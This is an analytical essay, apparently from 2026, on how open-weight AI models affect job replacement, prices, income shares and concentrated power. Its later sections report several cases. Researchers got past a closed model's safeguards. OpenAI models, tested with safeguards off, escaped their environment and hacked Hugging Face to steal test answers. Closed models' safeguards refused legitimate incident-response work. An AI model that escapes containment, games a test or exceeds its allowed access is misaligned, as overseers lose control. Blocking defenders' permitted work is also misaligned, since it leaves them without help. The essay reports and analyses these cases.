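Developers can turn a large open model into a small one that many more people can run. In an early case, DeepSeek trained a model with 8 billion weights to imitate its larger reasoning model. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

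American laboratories have accused Chinese ones of distilling their closed models, which means training new models on the closed models' outputs. If they are right, open models depend largely on work that closed laboratories paid for, as Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the Chinese laboratories rely on distillation. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation is getting harder, because training an agent depends on simulated workplaces and prompts that a laboratory can hide.

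So far that hasn't left open models behind. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. The new model's GDPval-AA rating is 261 points higher, enough to win about 82% of comparisons with its predecessor. Z.ai may have built good training environments of its own, distilled other models, or both. If it mostly distilled, open models can follow the frontier but would slow down whenever the closed laboratories did.

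### Why employers might adopt AI sooner

Lower prices matter most when running the AI is a large part of the cost. As with the freelance projects, trying AI first saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than the person's price times the AI's chance of success. Suppose the person charges $200, checking costs $20 and a closed model succeeds 40% of the time. The run must then cost less than $60. If it costs $150, hiring the person from the start is cheaper. An open model that cost a third as much, $50, would be worth trying if it succeeded as often. If it succeeded only 30% of the time, the limit would fall to $40, and hiring the person would still be cheaper.

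A cheap model that is slightly worse may not replace anyone in expensive work. Its advantage is much bigger in bulk work that needs little checking, such as sorting customer emails.

Open models could do work that privacy requirements keep closed to other models, however cheap those models are. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in July 2026 that companies not only pay for closed AI but also hand over data that teaches the supplier about their business, according to Huxiu's *Kimi K3 Leads the Open-Source Breakout* (2026). Nadella has a commercial interest, since Microsoft and Nvidia had just launched products for running models on laptops. Closed suppliers also commonly promise not to train on business customers' data. But that promise doesn't help a hospital or ministry that can't let its records leave its own machines, and open models are already more popular in highly regulated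 industries, according to *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026).

A company can also train an open model on its own kind of work. Harvey, an American legal AI firm, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3 and reported state-of-the-art results on complex legal tasks, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. This matters most if AI has to be specially prepared for each new job. Thousands of firms could then do that preparation at once, using data that no AI laboratory has. Displaced workers would have less time in their new jobs before AI could do those too.

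Few firms train models further yet. Guancha's *89% of US Firms' Open-Model Bill Goes to Chinese AI* (2026) covers a survey of 400 American business decision-makers that the investor Menlo Ventures commissioned in September 2026. In Menlo's report, only 10% of AI developers trained models further, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those relied on outside partners.

Open weights also make it safer to depend on AI. An employer that has dismissed its translators is in a weak position if its only supplier raises prices, withdraws the model or starts selling translations itself. With open weights, the employer can move the same model to another host. Fitz Nowlan, a vice-president at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that one attraction of open weights was avoiding a supplier who might become a competitor. Other companies could also host an open model if its developer ran short of computing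 capacity and had to ration access.

Finally, competition spreads these savings to firms that never download an open model. The investor Tomasz Tunguz says closed models advance the industry while open ones rapidly copy them and push prices down. Employers also face price competition. If one translation agency cuts its prices by 30%, its rivals have to find savings or lose customers, and open models let them all get the same tool at the same time.

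### What a free model doesn't pay for

A firm that runs an open model itself still has to pay for the hardware. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, which saves computation, but all of the weights have to be in memory. At one byte per weight, they would fill 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $875,000 at early-2025 prices, or about $600 a day over four years. At Kimi's $0.95 per task, the firm would need around 630 tasks a day to break even, before paying for electricity and staff. Most firms would do better to rent from a hosting company, but then they would again be sending their data to another company.

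Connecting a model to a company's records and rewriting the company's procedures cost about the same whether the model is open or closed. If a task costs $10 in model fees and $90 in checking, maintenance and management, eliminating the fees cuts the total by only 10%. An open model can also raise the other costs, because the company has to keep it running or pay a contractor to do so.

Users of open models may also bear more of the liability. Z.ai released a smaller version of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties. The supplier of a closed model can offer a contract with support and some compensation if things go wrong. For a hospital, that could be worth more than saving a few dollars per task.

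### How much people use open models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, recorded 2.2 billion downloads of about 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Downloads help show which developers' models people choose. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their share of downloads to independent developers and, in 2025, to Chinese companies. More developers began to specialise in compressing and adapting other people's models.

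Downloads are a poor measure of how much work a model does. An automated program may download the same model thousands of times, while a hosting company can download it once and serve a million people. Hugging Face lists 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month. If each download were a separate working copy, the copies would need about four million H100s, which is implausible.

Token counts come closer to measuring use. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue, though they cost on average six times as much as open ones and scored only about 10% higher on major tests. Customers often chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher.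 Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to the open model in those cases would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

They suggest that switching costs, trust in familiar brands or distrust of foreign models might explain this, but their data can't separate these causes. Or the tests may have overstated how good open models were, and customers who paid extra in 2025 may have noticed the difference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models.

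Use of open models has risen quickly since then. By mid-2026, they produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could classify as coming from open or closed models (*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). This is a reversal, but OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, so open models' share may be lower elsewhere.

Ordinary businesses are moving more slowly. In Menlo's report, open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year, and the accompanying growth figures imply that this is a share of tokens. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed ones, so they would have accounted for only about 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the fivefold price gap it reports does not favor them.

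The data company Databricks reported a faster rise in open models' share of its business customers' tokens, from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). The figures cover more than 10,000 organisations that use its gateway, a service for reaching different suppliers' models (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). A few heavy users could account for much of the rise, so it is compatible with Kulp's August finding that open models were "far from the norm" in business. Agents also use far more tokens than people who chat with a model, so a fourfold rise in token share doesn't mean that open models replaced four times as many workers.

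### Whether release changes the outcome or only the date

Closed models could already do most of the work that open models could do in late 2026. If an employer would save money by replacing someone with a closed model, open release mainly changes how much the employer saves. Release changes the decision when a closed model costs more than the person but an open one costs less, or when something other than price, such as privacy, rules out a closed model.

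Where price is the obstacle, release brings replacement forward by however long closed models would have taken to become equally cheap. In Menlo's figures, closed models cost 5.4 times as much as open ones, and the average open price had fallen 3.3-fold. If that fall took a year and closed prices fell at the same rate, they would reach today's open price after

log 5.4 / log 3.3 ≈ 1.4 years

The true delay could be shorter, because the averages include many small open models that can't do the same work as expensive closed ones. It could be longer, because closed suppliers might cut prices more slowly without open rivals. For routine work, a speed-up of a few months to two years seems plausible. For the hardest work there may be almost none, because only closed models can do it at first. Interconnects describes much the same pattern, in which closed models make more valuable tasks possible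 and costs fall sharply once an open model can do them.

Open release probably makes more difference to who is replaced. Suppose a task costs $50 when a person in New York does it and $5 when a person in Manila does. AI succeeds half the time, checking its work costs $1, and a person does the task when it fails. Trying AI first then saves money if the model costs less than $24 per attempt in New York, or less than $1.50 in Manila. A closed model at $3 is worth trying only in New York, while an open model at $0.50 is worth trying in both cities. Cheap open models could therefore replace workers in poorer countries, whose low wages would otherwise have protected them for longer.

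Open release may hardly change the end state. In Restrepo's model, the eventual cap on wages depends on how much compute it takes to do a person's work, which publishing the weights doesn't directly change. Release could still determine whether replacement happens if suppliers or governments would otherwise have prevented it, since people can run an open copy outside their restrictions.

Open release could also slow progress by taking away the profits that pay for the next closed model. There is little sign of this so far. Menlo put business spending on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at $122.7 billion in 2026. The supply of open models may be less secure than that of closed ones. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of what it costs developers, so developers must be releasing models for longer-term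 reasons, which could change. Meta, once the best-known American developer of open models, launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

Even if open release changes only when replacement happens, a difference of a year or two can matter a great deal to workers. Suppose AI eliminates 20% of the jobs at a firm where 10% of the staff leave each year anyway. If this happens over four years, the firm can avoid layoffs by leaving half of its vacancies unfilled. If it happens in one year, the firm has to lay off a tenth of its staff even if it fills no vacancies, and those workers will be looking for jobs while its competitors are also laying people off.

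## Who gets the income when model weights are open

When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the wage it saves goes to its AI suppliers, its customers or its own shareholders. Open release changes how much each gets, even where it doesn't change who loses a job.

Model owners, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, earn the markup, which is the price of a model's output minus the cost of producing it. Chip owners earn money from compute. They include Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the cloud companies that rent them out. Everyone else buys things that AI helps to produce, but most also sell their own work for a living, so cheaper AI helps them as customers and hurts them as workers.

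### One task at three prices

As an invented example, suppose a task takes $30 worth of a person's time. AI can do it equally well with $4 of compute, and the owner of a closed model charges $12. The customer saves $18 and the owner keeps a markup of $8. A person doing the same task can then charge at most $12.

Then a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model. Any hosting company can run it for $4, and competition pushes the price towards that. Customers keep the $8 that had gone to the model's owner, but the most a competing worker can charge also falls from $12 to $4. This maximum is Restrepo's compute cap on wages, and the closed supplier's markup had kept it $8 higher.

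Cheaper AI also increases demand. Suppose demand rises by about 1.5% for each 1% fall in price. Cutting the price to a third, from $12 to $4, would then multiply demand by 3^1.5, or about 5.2, but data centres take years to build. If the supply of compute can grow by only 54% in the meantime, compute will become more expensive until the price of AI reaches $9, where demand matches supply. Chip owners then take $5 of the $8 saving, and customers keep $3.

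| Per task | Closed supplier | Open models | Open models, scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $12 | $4 | $9 |
| Markup for the model's owner | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| Extra income for chip owners | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| Customer's saving compared with $30 | $18 | $26 | $21 |
| Most a competing worker can charge | $12 | $4 | $9 |

Someone who sells 1,000 of these tasks a year loses $8,000 when the price drops from $12 to $4. They get it back only if they also buy 1,000 such tasks, either directly or as part of other goods. If other work paid $10 for the same effort, they would switch to it and lose only $2,000. A pensioner who sells no work gains if the firms buying the tasks pass their savings on, though a firm with few rivals might keep them.

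### What the suppliers earn

Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its revenue was therefore about 2.1 times its compute costs, compared with three times in the example with the $12 price. Little of what remained after compute costs was profit, because the company also pays for staff and research. Adjusted operating income for the first half of the year, which excludes pay in shares, was $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's sales covered only about two-thirds of its compute costs.

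Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It made about 40 times as much profit in those three months as Anthropic did in six, though the two companies' profit measures aren't strictly comparable.

After the cost of making its products, Nvidia kept about three-quarters of what customers paid (a gross margin of 74.8%). So even the $4 cost of compute in the example includes substantial income for chip owners. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. If Nvidia supplied all of that at its usual margin, it would keep nearly $2.40 of the $4. The actual amount must be lower because the $4 also pays for electricity and other companies supply some of the equipment.

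Competition from open models first affects the markup on models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers the release of Kimi K3, concludes that this competition currently puts pressure mainly on models, and less on the other services that technology companies sell with them. It cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

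If open models forced Anthropic to lower its prices, it would find it hard to cut its costs. It has signed $630 billion of contracts for compute and can't cancel 70% of them, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic would still owe the data-centre companies, and its shareholders would bear the loss.

But the price may not fall all the way to $4. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that even drastic cost differences only partly shifted demand between models, and that closed suppliers kept their pricing power for the most important work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models limit what closed suppliers can charge even if nobody switches, because customers could switch. The two claims are compatible, since a closed supplier can charge extra for being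 better or more trusted, but only until its customers would rather switch.

A few closed suppliers competing with each other could also bring prices down. In the standard formula for *m* identical suppliers,

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / (*m* · *e*)

where *p* is the price, *c* is the cost, and *e* is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. With a cost of $4 and *e* at 1.5, a single supplier would charge $12, two would charge $6, three about $5.14 and ten about $4.29. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a similar model and finds that most of the change comes in going from one supplier to a handful.

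Anthropic's ratio of 2.1 suggests that closed models are not interchangeable, since even two identical suppliers would charge only 1.5 times the cost. So there is probably still a substantial markup for open models to compete away. If closed models were interchangeable, competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would already have given customers most of the $8, and open release would add little.

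Publishing weights does less to reduce concentration among the suppliers of compute. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Ownership of chips shows some signs of spreading. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in its latest quarter, while smaller AI clouds and other firms bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The two groups' growth rates imply that the largest companies' share of these purchases fell from about 69% to 56% in a year. But some of the smaller clouds rent their chips to the same few AI laboratories, and nearly all of these buyers still pay Nvidia.

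### Monopoly and wages when AI replaces workers gradually

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model how the price of AI affects the whole economy, including people who never buy it. They divide workers into three groups. AI can replace the first, such as translators and routine coders. The second, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI but could also do useful work elsewhere. The third, such as nurses, neither build AI nor can be replaced by it, and their pay rises in line with output.

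As with Restrepo's compute cap, a replaceable worker's wage has to equal the price of AI. In the simplest version of the model, only engineers build AI, and each engineer produces *A* units of it. Competition pushes the price of a unit down to its cost, which is the engineer's wage divided by *A*. The engineer's wage is therefore *A* times the replaceable worker's, however many of each there are. Retraining translators as engineers would give more people the higher wage, but it wouldn't change the ratio between the two wages.

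The table shows results from this version for an economy with equal numbers of engineers and replaceable workers, who start on equal pay. The third group is left out. In this example, AI is four times as productive as when firms first found it worth using, and output before AI is set at 100.

| Income | Before AI | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Engineers | 50 | 100 | 72 |
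| AI owner's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |

A monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it than competing firms would, so replaceable workers keep more of their income. If open release turned the monopoly into a competitive market and nothing else changed, these workers would lose another 10.

Redistribution reverses the ranking, because the competitive economy produces more to share. There, a 25% tax on engineers would restore replaceable workers to 50 and leave engineers with 75. Under a monopoly with untaxed profit, restoring replaceable workers to 50 would leave engineers with only 57. Taxing the profit alone wouldn't be enough at this stage, because replaceable workers have lost 15 and the profit is 12. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, the profit covers the loss only when *A* reaches about 5.9.

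As AI improves, the tax needed to keep replaceable workers at their old income peaks at 25% and then falls, to about 9% when *A* is 100, because engineers' pay grows so much. But the tax needed to keep replaceable workers' half share of output continues to rise, from 37.5% when *A* is 4 towards 50%.

Jackson and Kanik add that the same reasoning applies to any scarce resource that AI needs and that has other uses, such as computing infrastructure, energy or land. If the engineers' row in the table represented the owners of these resources, they would receive 100 under open competition, compared with 72 under monopoly. Chip owners gained $5 in the invented example through the same effect.

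The model makes the generous assumptions that everyone who loses a task finds other work, even if at lower pay, and that nobody has to recover the cost of developing AI. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether a monopoly might develop better AI, which could make up for the lost output.

### When a higher price doesn't bring the jobs back

Athey and Scott Morton (2025) are more pessimistic about monopoly in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. In their main model, a foreign supplier sells AI to a country's firms and charges each firm one fee for access and another for use. Firms in one sector either adopt AI completely or not at all, and those that adopt it no longer need unskilled workers. The displaced workers move into the rest of the economy, which lowers wages there.

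If the supplier then raises its fees slightly, the firms charge their customers more rather than rehire workers, and some firms close. Displaced workers can therefore be hurt by lower wages when AI arrives and again by higher prices when AI becomes more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

Their formula for the effect on the country's real income has three parts:

*W*₁ / *W*₀ = (*m*₀ / *m*₁)^*α* × (*F* / (*F* + *φ*))^(*α* / (*σ* − 1)) × *Y*₁ / *Y*₀

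*W* is real income, where 0 marks the economy without AI and 1 marks the economy with it. The first part measures how far AI lowers *m*, the cost of making one unit in the sector that uses it, and *α* is the share of people's spending that goes to that sector. The second part measures the loss of variety when the access fee *φ* is added to *F*, the existing cost of running a firm, and *σ* is higher when customers switch more easily between firms' products. The third part is the change in national income *Y* after paying the foreign supplier.

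Suppose *α* is one half, *σ* is 3 and AI lowers unit costs by 20%. With no access fee and no change in national income, real income rises by about 12%. If the access fee raises each firm's fixed cost by 25% and payments abroad reduce national income by 5%, the gain shrinks to about 0.5%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows how a supplier could take nearly all of a country's gain from AI while every firm still chooses to use it.

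The AI supplier usually charges as much as it can without driving firms back to human workers. If a government caps one of the supplier's two fees, the supplier raises the other. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that open models could restrain such suppliers. A firm that hosts an open model itself would avoid both fees, though the country would still have to import the chips to run it.

The two papers differ mainly on whether expensive AI protects workers, which depends on whether a higher price brings jobs back. Clients on a freelance site choose again for every project, so some would return to people as soon as AI cost more. A company that has closed its translation department probably wouldn't reopen it because of a 10% price rise. Jackson and Kanik's model seems a better guide to the first years of replacement, and Athey and Scott Morton's to what happens after firms have reorganised. Even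 in Athey and Scott Morton's model, unskilled workers can gain from more expensive AI if the rest of the economy needs skilled and unskilled people in nearly fixed proportions.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculate that an AI company that valued social welfare as well as profit should price close to cost, because the gains in efficiency outweigh the harm to some workers. They also find that a company that mainly wanted to avoid disrupting jobs should at first charge even more than the price that maximises profit. Once an equally good open model exists, no single company can choose between these pricing policies.

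One advantage of concentration is that it leaves more profit to tax. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* finds that with fewer suppliers, AI doesn't have to be as productive before a government can fund broad transfers from AI profits. It also warns about dependence on those suppliers and their bargaining power. Athey and Scott Morton think concentrated owners may have the political influence to resist taxes, so a government might still fail to collect the money.

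### The dispute of summer 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026. The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models, which creates competition in models, chips, cloud services and applications. They say this competition lowers costs and keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". They also say that businesses can own the value they create with an open model, and they want the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers.

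Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the investor Gavin Baker in an August exchange on X. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power "structurally", mainly because of scaling laws, the finding that models get predictably better with more training compute and data. He thought that open weights helped somewhat but came nowhere near solving the problem, and that they shift the concentration towards whoever has the most compute and chips, roughly the leading laboratories and perhaps the hardware companies. He wanted rules to constrain the leading laboratories but leave room for open models. In July he had already called harmless open models a public good, free apart from the compute needed to run them, in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026).

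Researchers with no models to sell had made a similar criticism earlier. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone doesn't spread power, because a few companies still control the compute, the data and the routes to customers. Large companies can gain from openness, since outside developers improve their tools for free. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, also criticizes the leading firms' power but is more hopeful about the benefits for others. He argues that even partly open models can help outside firms cut costs, build skills and perhaps catch up.

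Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain from their position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and customers who pay less for a model have more to spend on chips. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, another signatory, according to secwatch.observer. Microsoft, Dell and IBM sell computing equipment or services, Mistral publishes open models, and companies such as Replit build products on other companies' models and would like to pay less for them. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells closed models and would lose revenue to cheap open ones. OpenAI's position is harder to explain this way, because it also earns most of its money from closed models but signed, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*. Whittaker runs the nonprofit messaging service Signal, and West helps to lead the AI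 Now Institute. Neither organisation sells AI models, though both have long campaigned against the power of large technology companies.

The signatories are probably right about prices, since both economic models and the large price gap between open and closed models support their claim. But low model prices don't prevent the gains from going to a few companies if those companies supply the compute. Nvidia's profits fit Amodei's account better, and the signatories' request for wider access to compute suggests that they see the problem too.

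Amodei's argument leaves out how much of this concentration might be temporary. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% next quarter. Its high profits also give rivals a strong reason to make competing chips. If they succeed, the $5 of scarcity income in the example will shrink, and customers will keep the difference.

The opposite could also happen. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel says the two laboratories are on course to control most usable compute because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If so, they could lose their markup on models that others copy and still collect the income from scarce compute.

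### Whether sharing a model also shares income

Anyone who downloads an open model gets the same tool as everyone else, so the model alone can't earn them much. If they try to sell its output for more than the $4 it costs in compute, a competitor with the same download will charge less. To make a lasting profit, they have to add something others lack, as Harvey did when it combined Kimi K3 with its knowledge of legal work. The OECD paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds signs that generative AI creates opportunities for smaller firms, but also that it favours firms with stronger existing capabilities. Most people who lose a job to AI won't have a firm or valuable data.

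Open release spreads the gains from AI mostly through lower prices. Of the $30 that a replaced worker used to earn, customers get $18 under the closed supplier and $26 with open models, or $21 if chips are scarce. But people benefit from lower prices only in proportion to how much they buy. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the highest-earning tenth of Americans did about half of the country's consumer spending, so they would get about half of the savings if they bought the same mix of things as everyone else. Someone who loses a $40,000 wage and has $10,000 left to spend can't save more than $10,000 from lower prices, however far they fall.

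A country without AI companies has more to gain from open weights. If its firms pay a foreign supplier $12 a task, all of it leaves the country. If they instead run an open model in a local data centre for $4 a task, much of that still goes abroad for chips, but some pays local staff and electricity companies. The $8 they save stays in the country, though not necessarily with the people who lost their jobs.

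To share the income itself, a country would have to tax the owners of whatever remains scarce, or give people a stake in it. In late 2026 the scarce resource would be chips much more than models. A 10% tax on Nvidia's profit for one quarter would raise $6.5 billion, while the same tax on Anthropic's adjusted operating income for half a year would raise about $160 million.

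## Whether open weights protect people against concentrated power

Open weights do little to spread the income from AI, but they could still protect people politically. If power came to depend mainly on AI, no company or government could cut off people who ran their own copy of a good model, read their questions, or secretly replace the model with one designed to serve someone else. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

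### The argument from independence

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the developers of advanced AI. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. Regulators who want such a guarantee have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. But whoever runs the service still has the full model and can retrain it, use it without restrictions and build the next one faster than outsiders can. Howard feared that the resulting gap in power could destroy society.

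Howard was right that restrictions on customers don't restrict the supplier. But Howard also expected determined outsiders to catch up by stealing a model, training one for about $100 million, or linking gamers' computers. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Outsiders therefore depend more on what the leading companies choose to share than Howard expected.

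In an essay, Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only if a few companies let them. One of his examples is an Anthropic policy that let the company silently make some answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. They wouldn't have had this worry with a downloaded model, because its weights stay the same until the user changes them.

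Konwinski doesn't want openness regardless of the consequences, though. The essay proposes a research commons in which public and charitable money would pay for enough compute to work at the frontier, and acknowledges that the commons would have less to spend than the largest laboratories. This seems a better answer to the cost problem than publishing weights alone.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, gives the most concrete case. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since closed models usually require a card from a bank the company trusts. Running an open model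 on her own laptop avoids these problems.

But Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need, and that running good AI locally is still at an early stage. The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), also by Gladstein, describes the compromise the foundation gives activists, a system that lets them choose between a leading closed model and a private model on rented machines. The private model runs in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of the hardware that the cloud company can't read.

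That is much better than handing over the plan for a protest, but the activist still depends on the cloud company to keep the service running and on the chip maker's security protections to keep the plan secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from such environments using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

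On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It explained later that month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had done this because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

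The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says the report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. But Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from China. If so, the order cut off Canadians and Germans without keeping the ability to find these flaws from China. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted, but the government did lift it after less than three weeks, which is consistent with Anthropic's account.

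Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the restored service was slightly more restrictive than before.

The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off customers of a supplier based in its country. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working and customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. A company worried only about losing Anthropic could protect itself by signing a contract with a second closed supplier.

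A second American supplier gives a customer much less protection if the American government might stop both. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of cutting the customer off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if half of each supplier's risk comes from a government order that would stop both, the chance is about 2.6%, ten times as high. Such an order is plausible because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed.

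An open model would have given those countries real protection. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 became unavailable, at about a fifth of the cost of leading American models, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. A foreign hospital that had already downloaded a similar model could have kept using it whatever Washington decided. But the hospital would still need chips, and the United States restricts chip exports too.

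### When closed models refused to help

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the internal systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, leaving a log of more than 17,000 actions. The security team first tried to use leading closed models to work out what the agent had done. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

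The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI did in hours what would usually take days. Using a local model also meant that none of the stolen passwords in the log had to leave the company.

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately turned off (OpenAI, 2026). The models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. So a closed laboratory could run its models without the usual safeguards, while the victim of the resulting attack couldn't get help from closed models. This is very close to the gap Howard described, although nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

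Hugging Face doesn't name the suppliers whose models refused, and says the incident isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Suppliers can also make exceptions for people they trust. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security teams, but only after the emergency, and OpenAI decides who gets in. The security training organisation SANS advises companies to test a capable open model before they need one, rather than treat an exception process as their fallback.

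Hugging Face was unusually well placed to follow that advice because it had plenty of chips, expert staff and a business built on open models. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation could do the same job with a model of 27 billion weights. A small charity would probably have to rent the hardware or ask for help.

### A citizen's copy against a state's data centre

GLM-5.3, the next version, needs about ten Nvidia H100 chips to hold its weights at one byte per weight. A government with 100,000 of those chips could run about 10,000 copies, while most citizens couldn't afford to run one. In *All Watched Over*, Barak compares today's AI to the room-sized computers of the 1960s. Hobbyists in the 1970s hoped to replace those computers with cheap machines that would free people from large institutions. Personal computers did become cheap, but Barak points out that AI is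 moving into ever larger data centres.

How much the lag of four to ten months between closed and open models matters depends on whether the citizen is competing with the state. A good enough model can help someone understand an eviction notice even if the government has better ones. But someone trying to hide from government hackers needs to be nearly as good as they are, so the lag could be decisive. Gladstein's claim that the latest open models are all any activist needs is plausible for planning and research, but much less so for security.

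Authoritarian governments can also download open models. Gladstein accepts this but expects dissidents to gain more, because dictators already have public relations firms, investigators and banks, while most dissidents have none. Gladstein's evidence consists of examples, such as online museums for political prisoners and tools for communicating when the internet is down. These examples show that AI can help activists, but not that it helps them more than it helps the governments they oppose.

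I expect Gladstein's comparison to fail for surveillance, because even rich dictatorships have had too few people to read everything they collect. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people. If each of those people produced 5,000 tokens of messages and phone calls a day, GLM-5.3 could process all of it for about $112,000 a day, or $41 million a year, at the list price of $1.40 per million tokens. Setting up the surveillance would cost far more, but a shortage of readers would no longer limit it.

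A company that keeps its model's weights closed could refuse to serve a secret police force. China's government has Chinese companies to build what it wants, so open release probably makes more difference to smaller dictatorships that couldn't develop a good model themselves. Open release would also help dissidents in those countries, but the police usually have more chips to run models on.

### What the maker leaves in the weights

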